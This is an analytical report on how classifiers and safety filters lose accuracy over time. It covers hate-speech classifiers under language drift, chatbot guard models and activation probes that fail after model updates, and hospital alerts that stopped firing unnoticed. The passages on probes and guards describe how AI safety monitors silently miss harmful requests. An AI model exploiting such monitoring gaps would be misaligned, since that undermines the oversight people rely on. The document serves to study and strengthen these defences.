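Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, compared two classifiers using 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected 6.6% of the comments. One classifier was trained only on comments from before the test period, which was the last eight months. The control was trained on the same number of comments, drawn at random from all 20 months. Neither was trained on any of the test comments.

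The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

In this report's opening example of 1,000 harmful messages, F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.60 over the year. In the German study, the control classifier scored an F1 of 0.632 and the one trained only on earlier comments scored 0.590, so a random split would have overstated performance by about 0.04.

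The gap averaged about 0.04 from November to February and 0.10 from March to June 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic brought many new words into the comments. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April. By June, the classifier trained on earlier comments scored 0.473 and the control 0.572. Since November, the first had fallen by 0.18 and the control by 0.12. The control may have fallen because later comments were harder to judge, but some of its fall may have been decay, since only a third of its training data came from the test period.

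In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five four-month blocks and trained a classifier on each. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 when they tested a classifier on later comments, but by little or nothing when they tested it on earlier ones. They suggest that news coverage keeps its old vocabulary while adding to it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that small language models trained on single years of web text also did worse on text from later years than on text from earlier ones.

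### When a lower score is not decay

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) reported one of the best-known drops in classifier performance. They trained two classifiers to recognise hate speech against immigrants in Italian tweets, using about 11,000 examples from 2015 to 2017. One was AlBERTo, a language model already trained on a large collection of Italian tweets, and the other was a simpler statistical classifier. Between September 2018 and February 2019, AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.227 and the simpler classifier's by 0.284. Franzese and colleagues cite the study as evidence of "sharp performance drops" on data distant in time.

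However, the share of hateful tweets in the test sets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. The table shows how AlBERTo's results changed, with the share of harmless tweets flagged calculated from the other figures.

| Training data | Test month | Hateful share | Coverage | Precision | Harmless tweets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | September 2018 | 32.5% | 54% | 60% | 17% | 0.56 |
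| 2015–2017 | February 2019 | 8.6% | 71% | 22% | 24% | 0.33 |
| September 2018–January 2019 | February 2019 | 8.6% | 54% | 36% | 9% | 0.43 |

Coverage rose, so the old classifier was missing a smaller share of hateful tweets. If 32.5% of the February tweets had been hateful, the same coverage and rate of false alarms would have produced an F1 of about 0.64, higher than in September. The same calculation for the simpler classifier gives 0.57, also higher than its September score of 0.54. The fall in F1 therefore comes from the change in the proportion of tweets that were hateful. The researchers suspect that this proportion partly reflects labelling errors, because the people labelling the tweets worked from guidelines with older examples and may have judged the 2019 tweets inconsistently.

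Some researchers use macro F1 when the share of hateful posts varies. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) does so because that share ranges from 24% to 69% across its datasets. But macro F1 still depends on the share of hateful posts, because it includes the F1 for those posts.

Comparing two classifiers on the same month avoids this problem. In February, AlBERTo trained on the previous five months reached a macro F1 of 0.679, against 0.587 for the version trained on 2015–2017 data. The two training sets were similar in size, so the newer examples were more useful. Training on only 2,000 tweets from January gave 0.673, and adding the 11,000 old tweets lowered the score to 0.636.

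Some of this advantage may not come from changes in language. Twitter's software had cut the older training tweets to 140 characters, while the newer training tweets and the test tweets were complete. The benefit also depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. In a sample of 2,000 February tweets, retraining would avoid about 270 false alarms but add about 29 misses, so it would do more harm than good if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Other ways of retraining may reduce misses. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that its selective updating method caught more toxic posts than leaving the classifier unchanged.

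### Twenty models on six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them language models trained on far more text than the classifiers above. All are now old, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is several generations behind current models. The models labeled 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, as toxic or respectful. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, and most of the other models' scores also fell.

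This cannot be decay in the usual sense, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the posts. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, because these are more common in their training data. If so, the models should miss more hateful posts from later years.

The published scores suggest that GPT-4o did not decay. One of the other models labelled every post as respectful, so the share of hateful posts can be calculated from its score. That share apparently fell from about 50% in 2017 to 30% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its precision fell from about 72% to 48%. The smaller share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for four fifths of the fall in F1. The rest comes from a modest rise in false alarms, from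 about 31% to 36% of harmless posts.

GPT-3.5 provides another check, because its training data ended in September 2021. Its score fell by 0.034 between the 2021 and 2022 posts, almost the same as GPT-4o's drop of 0.028. If unfamiliar language were the main problem, GPT-3.5's score should have dropped much more than GPT-4o's.

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but one sentence in each pair contained a word or sense that had emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "ice" for a petrol or diesel vehicle. Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Some of these changes may not be misses, since the second answer may be the right one. A low rate can also be misleading. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filtering service, never changed its answer within a pair because it gave the same answer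 for every sentence in the test.

The experiment had no pairs in which one familiar word replaced another, so it cannot separate the effect of new words from the effect of any change in wording. The results by year suggest that novelty mattered little. GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 12.4% of the pairs with words from 2020, 21.8% of those with words from 2021, and 12.4% of those with words from 2022, after its training data ended.

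### Do old benchmarks still rank models correctly?

AI developers often measure safety with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled examples. Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that these go out of date as language changes. They ranked the 20 models on four static benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from the dated Reddit posts. They reported correlations from −0.15 to −0.28, which they describe as a clear misalignment. With only 20 models, however, all four 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the correlations do not show that the rankings are opposed.

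The figures also appear to be wrong. Ranking the models by the average scores in the paper's tables gives correlations of about +0.7 with all four benchmarks. For example, the five models that did worst on the Reddit posts were all in the bottom seven on HateCheck, one of the static benchmarks. So the static benchmarks ranked these models in much the same order as the dated posts did.

The evidence that old test results become less useful is better, though it does not concern hate speech. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering medical questions. The average error was about a third lower when they predicted a model's score for the next year from the latest year alone than from the average of all past years. Scores did not always fall, however. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on recent examples than on older ones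 in a test of scientific citations, but better in a test based on news articles. An old benchmark can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model.

The classifier may change as well as the language. Google updates its Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes earlier research in which Perspective's scores varied enough between periods to alter the ranking of the models it was used to evaluate. To compare a new score with one from a previous year, researchers need to run both sets of text through the same version.

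### Newer models and new words

A newer model still knows little about words that appeared after its training. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested whether 21 models could define newly coined Korean words. GPT-5.6 Sol, with training data up to February 2026, correctly defined 57.5% of the words from before that date and 19.5% of later ones. Claude Sonnet 5, whose data ended a month earlier, scored 40.8% and 11.2%. Given one sentence using the word, both models correctly defined about 42% of the later words.

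A model's vocabulary is also less current than the stated end of its training data suggests. When Kim and colleagues analyzed five models more closely, the models could define only 13% to 30% of the Korean words from the final year of their training data, perhaps because little text had used those words yet. Models have similar trouble with Chinese. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), the best of 18 models correctly defined 68% of a set of new expressions.

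A classifier can recognise a harmful message without being able to define every word in it. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 tweets that used slang for opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently. To imitate new slang, each slang word was then replaced with the name of a Pokémon character. GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right at least 90% of the time on the original tweets. After the replacement, they caught an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, with 98% precision. A US Drug Enforcement Administration word list, which had caught nearly all the original opioid tweets, now caught only 10%. Only the slang words changed, so the loss can't be due to a different mix of tweets or topics. This is strong evidence that such models lose coverage when slang changes, but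 far less than a list does, because they can use the rest of the sentence.

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful uses of Chinese expressions that look harmless, such as "Android" as an insult for people of low status. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of 490 harmful sentences. GPT-4o caught 56%, and Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, caught 92%. Gemini's more recent knowledge probably helped, but newer models are also better at reasoning about context. The service that caught nothing also missed every harmful sentence in a comparison test without new expressions, so new language does not explain its failure.

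The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web for unfamiliar expressions. Its coverage rose from 62% to 93%. A version trained without web search reached 88%, so most of the gain came from the training, which used other expressions of the same kind. Search helped more with expressions that the original model had not recognised, raising coverage from 85% to 94%. However, the test favoured search because Cui and colleagues included an expression only if the first page of Google results revealed its harmful meaning, which would have excluded codes that only a small group understands.

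## Safety filters around AI chatbots

A chatbot may have several layers of filters around it, and each has a part that can go out of date.

### What stays fixed in each layer

The simplest layer is a list of blocked terms. China's safety requirements for generative AI, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET has translated into English, include a section on a "keyword library". According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets a minimum of 10,000 entries. This minimum is easy to check but does not measure coverage, because a library can still have 10,000 entries after people stop using the terms in it.

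Another layer is a written list of the categories of harm that the filters should stop. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by the company Astroware on its own filter, counts roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier openly available filters. Newer lists are more detailed. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists 28 categories, *SingGuard* (2026) lists more than 80 types of risk, and *HaloGuard* lists 2,940 subcategories.

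Developers then train a guard model on examples of the listed harms. For HaloGuard, language models wrote harmful prompts for each subcategory of harm, and for each prompt they wrote a harmless one on the same topic, with similar words but a different intent. The pairs are meant to keep the guard from relying on keywords, which would make it flag a journalist's question about malware along with a criminal's.

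The last layer reads the chatbot's own model. As the model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers (x) by a fixed weight (w), adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total reaches a fixed threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ T

Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and take much less compute to run than a second language model. Google has used them against misuse of Gemini, as Shire and Kim note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026).

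These filters can decay in two main ways. A new kind of harm can fall outside the category list, or a probe can stop reading the chatbot's model correctly after the developer updates the model.

### Harms outside the list

YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard both let an operator add or redefine categories without retraining the guard. If this worked reliably, updating a guard would be as easy as editing a blocklist. However, much of the evidence on new categories comes from image filters, and it is discouraging. *SafeVision* (2025) tested models on eight categories that its guard's training data did not cover, including gambling and cults. Each model received a written policy and four examples. Two specialised guards did much worse than general-purpose models, but the SafeVision guard, whose training included more varied questions, did about as well as them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*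 (2026) similarly describes guards trained on fixed policies as struggling when a new policy adds or redefines a harm.

Training a guard to follow written policies helps only a little. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data of a small text guard raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test using the same kind of policies, but made little difference on two other tests. The guard seems to have learned those particular policies more than how to apply policies in general.

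### Retraining a guard for each new threat

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, instead retrains its guard whenever its staff confirm a gap. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been running since April 2026. Some gaps involve familiar harmful requests disguised in new ways. Others involve harmful subjects that the guard was not trained to recognize. Most of these are found by customers, such as a bank that notices the guard letting through requests for help with gambling.

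Staff write a description of the gap and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every usable example that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It trains a new guard on these and the examples from earlier rounds. It releases the new guard if F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and F1 on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than 0.05. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Doing the same job by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours.

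Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the system dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The system failed on it twice, and staff took over. Over the two months, the system dealt with an average of seven threats a month, about double the three or four that Sangfor's staff had managed before.

The table gives F1 scores for six of the threats and includes three guards from other companies that stayed unchanged. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

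| Guard | False territorial claims | Misinformation that could cause injury | Help with gambling | Three new disguises | Six general safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, March 2026 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
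| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The updates barely reduced the guard's performance on general screening. After six rounds, it scored lower than at the start on only one of the six general tests, by 0.002. Some drops along the way were larger. The gambling update, for example, lowered the score on that same test by 0.04, but later updates recovered most of the loss.

The March version of the guard caught only 43% of the requests for help with gambling. It caught 97% of harmful requests written in one of the new disguises, but also flagged 67% of harmless requests written in the same style. After the relevant updates, the guard caught at least 97% of harmful requests in both cases and flagged less than 2% of harmless ones.

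Not all of these low starting scores are evidence of decay. Help with gambling is not a new harm, so Sangfor's guard probably had that gap when it was released. Ming and colleagues also chose the six threats because Sangfor's guard had let them through, which made its low scores almost certain. The other guards follow different policies, and LlamaGuard's American developer, Meta, had little reason to train it on China's rules about territorial claims. The researchers ran each guard with its official instructions, so they apparently didn't add the new categories to YuFeng-XGuard, although it allows such additions.

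The final scores may be slightly too high. The test messages came mainly from Sangfor's traffic. Two versions needed extra training because they scored below 0.95, and the team appears to have measured those scores on the same test sets it used for the published results. Ming and colleagues also built tests from other researchers' published attacks, but only for the three disguises. On those tests, average F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.94.

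The guard is a Sangfor product, two of the eight authors work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The team has released its test sets, so other people can check the scores, but not the figure of 14 out of 15 or how many harmful requests the guard still misses in live traffic. The figure of 16 to 24 hours excludes the time before anyone noticed the threat.

Human confirmation seems worth the effort. AdaptiveGuard, a competing system that retrains only when requests look unusual, did not react to the false territorial claims or the dangerous misinformation because both read like ordinary text.

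### Turning user reports into rules

Retraining a guard takes thousands of examples and powerful hardware. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) instead leaves the guard unchanged and adds written rules to its instructions. At the end of each day, a language model writes general rules from the mistakes users have reported. One such rule allows people in confidential professions to share information that is already public. When a new request resembles a stored rule, the system includes that rule in the guard's instructions. If similar cases have different correct answers, the system also writes narrower rules for those cases.

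A rule based on one or two reports could easily be wrong, so LiSA waits for more evidence before using a general rule. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, the system represents the rule's unknown reliability by the probability distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). It uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of that distribution is at least 0.55. When no report contradicts the rule, the 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/(s+1)):

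four supporting reports: 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.549

five supporting reports: 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.607

A rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it. This requirement is loose because, when the language model writes a rule, every report from that day with the same correct answer (allow or refuse) counts as support, even if it concerns a different situation.

Tests of LiSA used two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The unchanged guard averaged a macro F1 of 0.82, and LiSA raised it to 0.96 after five to ten simulated days. When 20% of the reports were wrong, LiSA still reached 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a version that used general rules without waiting for evidence.

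Each simulated day brought 50 or 60 requests from a fixed collection, and no new kind of harm appeared partway through, so the simulation did not test recovery from drift. The guard improved by learning standards it had not matched on the first day. The system also received a report of every mistake. In practice, people who get a harmful request past a filter have little reason to report it, so most reports would probably concern false alarms.

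The final tests came from the same three collections, so they do not show whether the added rules cause mistakes on other kinds of request. Any such mistakes should be limited, because the guard works as before when no stored rule applies. Eight of the nine authors are affiliated with Google, and most of the detailed results use Google's models, though LiSA also improved a guard based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

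### When the model beneath a probe changes

A probe can fail even if the harms stay the same, because its weights fit the activations of one model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) points out that developers typically need new labelled examples when they switch to a model from another company or of a different size. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run, so somebody will notice. An update that keeps the number the same is more dangerous because the probe still produces scores, much as a hospital alert keeps running after a laboratory changes a test's code.

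In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They simulated drift by altering the embeddings artificially, without updating the model, and left the classifier unchanged. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates toxic comments from harmless ones, fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong answers. Somebody monitoring only the confidence scores could easily have missed the failure.

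The paper describes the change that caused this as tiny, about 2% of an embedding's length or a turn of 1°. But in the main version of the experiment, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, in an embedding with a total length of 1. The combined length of the noise is:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

This rotates the embedding by about 31°. Another version added the same small vector to every embedding. That should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. But the paper reports an AUC of around 0.5 here too, which is hard to reconcile with its formula. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

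Real updates can move activations just as far without doing this damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to newer models that developers had built from those four. Some of the newer models had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model. Their activations for the same prompt differed from the original's by roughly 16° to 38°, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than about 0.01 on the main test. This is probably because real training moves similar prompts in similar ways, which keeps harmful and harmless prompts apart, whereas random noise mixes them.

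In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that real changes to two models did more damage to probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, seldom affected them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes that detect personal information were affected most. The results may be worse than Tsatsos's partly because Duan tested probes at six depths within each model, including some that a developer might not have chosen. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered almost all of the lost AUC, so those models still contained the information that probes need.

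### An alarm threshold that no longer fits

AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A working filter also needs a threshold, and a model update can make that threshold wrong even if the order of the scores stays the same. Shire and Kim tested this on 16 real updates to publicly available models. They tested two of the updates with a second set of prompts, for 18 comparisons in total. In each comparison, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the original model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model.

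False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven. The table shows the largest rise in false alarms and the one clear loss of coverage.

| Update | False alarms (share of harmless prompts) | Coverage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
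| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → under 0.1% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

An update that shifts every score by the same amount can change a probe's false-alarm rate without changing its AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If every score falls by the same amount, the probe flags 0.04%. In 57 of 63 cases from the real updates, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5.

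None of the 18 comparisons met Duan's AUC-based criteria for an outdated probe, so checking AUC gave no warning. Tracking how often the probe fires could reveal a large change, but in the update that halved coverage, false alarms also almost disappeared, and an operator might mistake that for an improvement.

The study probably overstates how often an ordinary update causes this problem. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of updates that mostly compared a base model with the chat model built from it, a switch that a company is unlikely to make in a running chatbot. The researchers also gave the chat models in that group plain prompts, without the formatting they normally receive. In the other group, which mostly used the normal formatting, false alarms at least doubled in two of nine updates, and the prompt format changed along with the model in both. The format did not change in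 the update that halved coverage, but one case is too few to tell how common such losses are. All the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters.

Shire and Kim recommend keeping the harmless prompts that set the original threshold and scoring them again after every update, which requires no new labels. In the first group, an estimate based on the average and spread of these scores caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the AUC check. The estimate also raised an alarm in about 10% of the other cases.

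Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first group. Duan's repair, which converts the new activations into the old model's form, was less reliable at restoring the false-alarm rate. It preserved the AUC, but one version of the conversion left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine comparisons. A new threshold does not necessarily restore coverage. For the Mistral base model in the table, coverage fell from 40% before the update to 35% afterwards with the new threshold. The operator cannot detect that loss with harmless prompts alone, and so also needs a stored set of labelled harmful prompts.

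## Hospital alerts that stopped firing without anyone noticing

Hospital alerts can fail for much the same reason as a probe whose underlying model has changed. They depend on codes and software that other people maintain, and they keep running after those people change something. The staff who change a code usually don't know that an alert relies on it. Hospital alerts show how much a rule can decay even when nobody is trying to evade it.

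### How an alert decides whether to fire

An electronic health record stores a patient's drugs, test results and diagnoses largely as codes. Certain events, called triggers, make the software check an alert's conditions against those codes. A trigger might be a doctor opening a patient's chart, ordering a drug or discharging the patient. If all the conditions hold, the clinician sees a message, often with a suggested order.

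Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert of this kind for amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Amiodarone commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive, so the hospital wanted patients to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The rule had two conditions:

amiodarone on the medication list for at least a year, and no TSH result in the past year → suggest a TSH test

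*Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) followed 1,306 patients for 18 months after they started long-term amiodarone treatment. About 17% had no recorded thyroid test in that time, although guidelines recommend one every six months. Of those tested, 18% developed an underactive thyroid and 7% an overactive one. These rates may somewhat overstate the risk for patients in general, since doctors are more likely to test people who have symptoms.

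A changed code can cause missed alerts or false alarms, depending on whether the rule checks that something is present or absent. The amiodarone alert fires when a patient is on the drug and has no recent thyroid test. If the drug's code changes, the software can't find the drug and the alert doesn't fire. A change to the test's code makes the alert fire for patients who have already had the test, as happened at another hospital when "TSH" became "TSH3".

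### The amiodarone alert

In November 2009 the Brigham's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for patients who were already taking the drug, because their records still had the old code, but it didn't fire for patients who started later and had the new one.

For the first year, this did not change how many times the alert fired per day, because patients qualified for it only after taking amiodarone for a year. After that, the number fell slowly as patients with the old code came off the drug and patients with the new code took their place.

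Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, discovered the failure by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several products. He picked this alert as an example, and it didn't fire for several test patients even though they had taken the drug for over a year without a TSH test. Staff corrected the rule the next day, and the firing rate jumped.

Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a straight line to the daily counts from before and after the failure, allowing for lower numbers at weekends. The line predicted 33,293 firings during the 39 months of the failure, but the alert fired 23,519 times, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. Since nothing was missing in the first year, the shortfall over the remaining 27 months was probably around 40%, and it must have been larger by the end.

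The number of patients affected is lower, because the alert can fire many times for one patient. The estimate may also be slightly too high. Once staff corrected the rule, it fired for everyone who had gone without a reminder, which could have raised the later counts used to fit the line. The firing data can't show whether any patient was harmed.

### Three other failures at the same hospital

The researchers then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts. An alert reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children.

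Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert could never fire. An analyst may have meant to edit a different rule. The hospital's change log, which staff filled in by hand, listed no edits to this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Someone had later removed the two conditions, also without recording it.

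The rule itself had changed, so this was not decay in the sense used here. But the change went unnoticed for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that about 208 alerts a day were missing during that time.

The third failure followed a software upgrade. Programmers had tidied the code that processes reminders to stop variables in different parts of the program from clashing. They did not intend to change how any alert worked, but numerous reminders began to appear for the wrong patients, often several times, and users complained immediately. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test.

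The fourth affected an alert that suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. A separate service identified which drugs counted. After a server restart, a database fault made the service report that no drugs belonged to this class, so the alert fired even for patients who were taking aspirin. Users reported the problem almost at once, but the hospital took nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause.

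| Alert | What changed | How long it lasted | Difference from expected firings | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code | 39 months | −9,774 | A demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule, probably by mistake | 850 days | −176,708 | Graphs of firing rates |
| All reminders | The record software | A few days | +859,182 | User complaints |
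| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An external drug classification | 19 days | +69,592 | User complaints |

The two failures that caused missed alerts lasted more than two years, while the two that caused false alarms ended within three weeks. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that doctors can report an obviously wrong alert, such as a suggestion to order a mammogram for a baby boy, whereas to notice a missing alert they would have to remember that it should have appeared.

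### What breaks alerts and who notices

The 68 faulty alerts that Wright and colleagues later collected from 14 American sites include an even clearer example of a failure that users didn't report. One hospital sent orders for scans to an outside service, which assessed whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault kept the service's answers from reaching the hospital for four days. The alert had fired over 1,000 times a day, and it stopped completely. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected the failure.

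The researchers found these cases through 92 interviews at five organisations, an online form, firing data from four organisations and the comments that clinicians at one site had typed when dismissing alerts. They then sorted the cases by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An alert meant for inhaled fluticasone also fired for the nasal spray |
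| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | A rule for all heparins left out one kind |
| New code or term | 10 | A drug list lacked a new brand of carbamazepine |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer systems | 7 | An unfinished rule went live along with finished ones |
| New kind of value | 6 | Weights changed from pounds to kilograms |
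| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification stopped working |
| Message that didn't match the logic | 3 | The text mentioned a patient's problem list, but the rule also searched past visits |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody switched on a flu vaccine alert for the season |
| Shared part changed | 1 | An edit to a list of diagnoses for one rule broke another |

The first two causes account for 25 of the 68 cases and reflect poor design more than decay. Another 20 cases came from new codes, new values and failures of outside services, where the rule stayed the same but something it depended on changed. The software defects are also partly a form of decay, because they almost always appeared during upgrades.

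Users reported 37 of the 68 failures. Reviews of firing data revealed 17, but the researchers did some of those reviews themselves, so hospitals probably find a smaller share this way normally. Testing revealed only five, partly because the collection generally left out faults that testers had caught before an alert went live.

The alert fired when it shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to fire when it should have in 18. These counts are not a reliable measure of how common each kind of failure is, because more than half of the cases came from user reports, and users are much more likely to report an alert they see than one that never appears.

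The two studies are not independent evidence because they share some examples, including the amiodarone demonstration and the lead-test alert from the Brigham.

The widely quoted figure that 93% of chief medical information officers had seen at least one malfunction comes from a survey in the earlier study. These officers are usually doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Wright and colleagues emailed the survey to the mailing list of the officers' professional organisation, the Association of Medical Directors of Information Systems, and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven respondents reported a malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year.

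The researchers say the sample was not representative. People who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to answer, so the 93% figure could be too high, but the two respondents who reported none may have had alerts that were failing unnoticed. The survey is good evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital with home-built software, since nearly all recent contributors to the mailing list worked at organisations with commercial systems. It can't show what share of all hospitals had the problem.

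The most common causes in the survey were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. Mistakes in building or designing a rule, the leading causes in the collection of 68, do not appear in the results because the survey did not list them as options. Only two respondents were very confident that their hospital's procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

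### How often alerts break

A collection of known failures can't show how common failures are, so somebody has to examine a whole set of alerts, including those nobody has complained about. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examines 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland, from January 2010 to July 2015. Because some alerts were newer than others, the researchers counted time in alert-months, where one alert active for one month counts as one, and the total was 8,300.

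An expert looked at a graph of each alert's firing history and found 21 anomalies, where an alert departed from its usual pattern. The team also tried statistical tests for unusual counts. After searching records and talking to staff, the researchers confirmed four of the 21 anomalies as malfunctions and eight as false positives, but could not classify the other nine. In the false positives, the firing rate had changed for a good reason. For instance, an alert about a shortage of the anaesthetic propofol stopped when the shortage ended.

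Three of the four malfunctions caused misses:

- An alert was meant to send doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin to a standard set of orders. It looked for a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy replaced the dummy with the real drug, and the alert fell from at least 60 firings a month to fewer than ten.
- An alert about flu vaccination before discharge stayed off for two whole winters. The analyst who normally switched it on each year was on leave both times.
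- An alert for missing height measurements in cancer patients, whose chemotherapy doses often depend on height, stopped when the hospital closed the clinic's "department" in its software. Such departments exist mainly for billing and scheduling, so one can disappear while the clinic carries on as before.

The fourth confirmed malfunction involved an alert about drugs for coronary artery disease, which began firing at least twice as often on the day somebody edited it. The edit added more drugs that should have stopped the alert from firing, so it should have fired less often, and nobody could explain the increase. The enoxaparin case is not fully explained either, because the published dates put the fall in firings in May 2015 and the pharmacy's change in July.

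Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four before the study. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts should expect one or two malfunctions a year. With 200 alerts, a year contains 2,400 alert-months, so the calculation is:

four confirmed malfunctions: 4 ÷ 8,300 × 2,400 ≈ 1.2 a year

if all nine unclassified anomalies were malfunctions too: 13 ÷ 8,300 × 2,400 ≈ 3.8 a year

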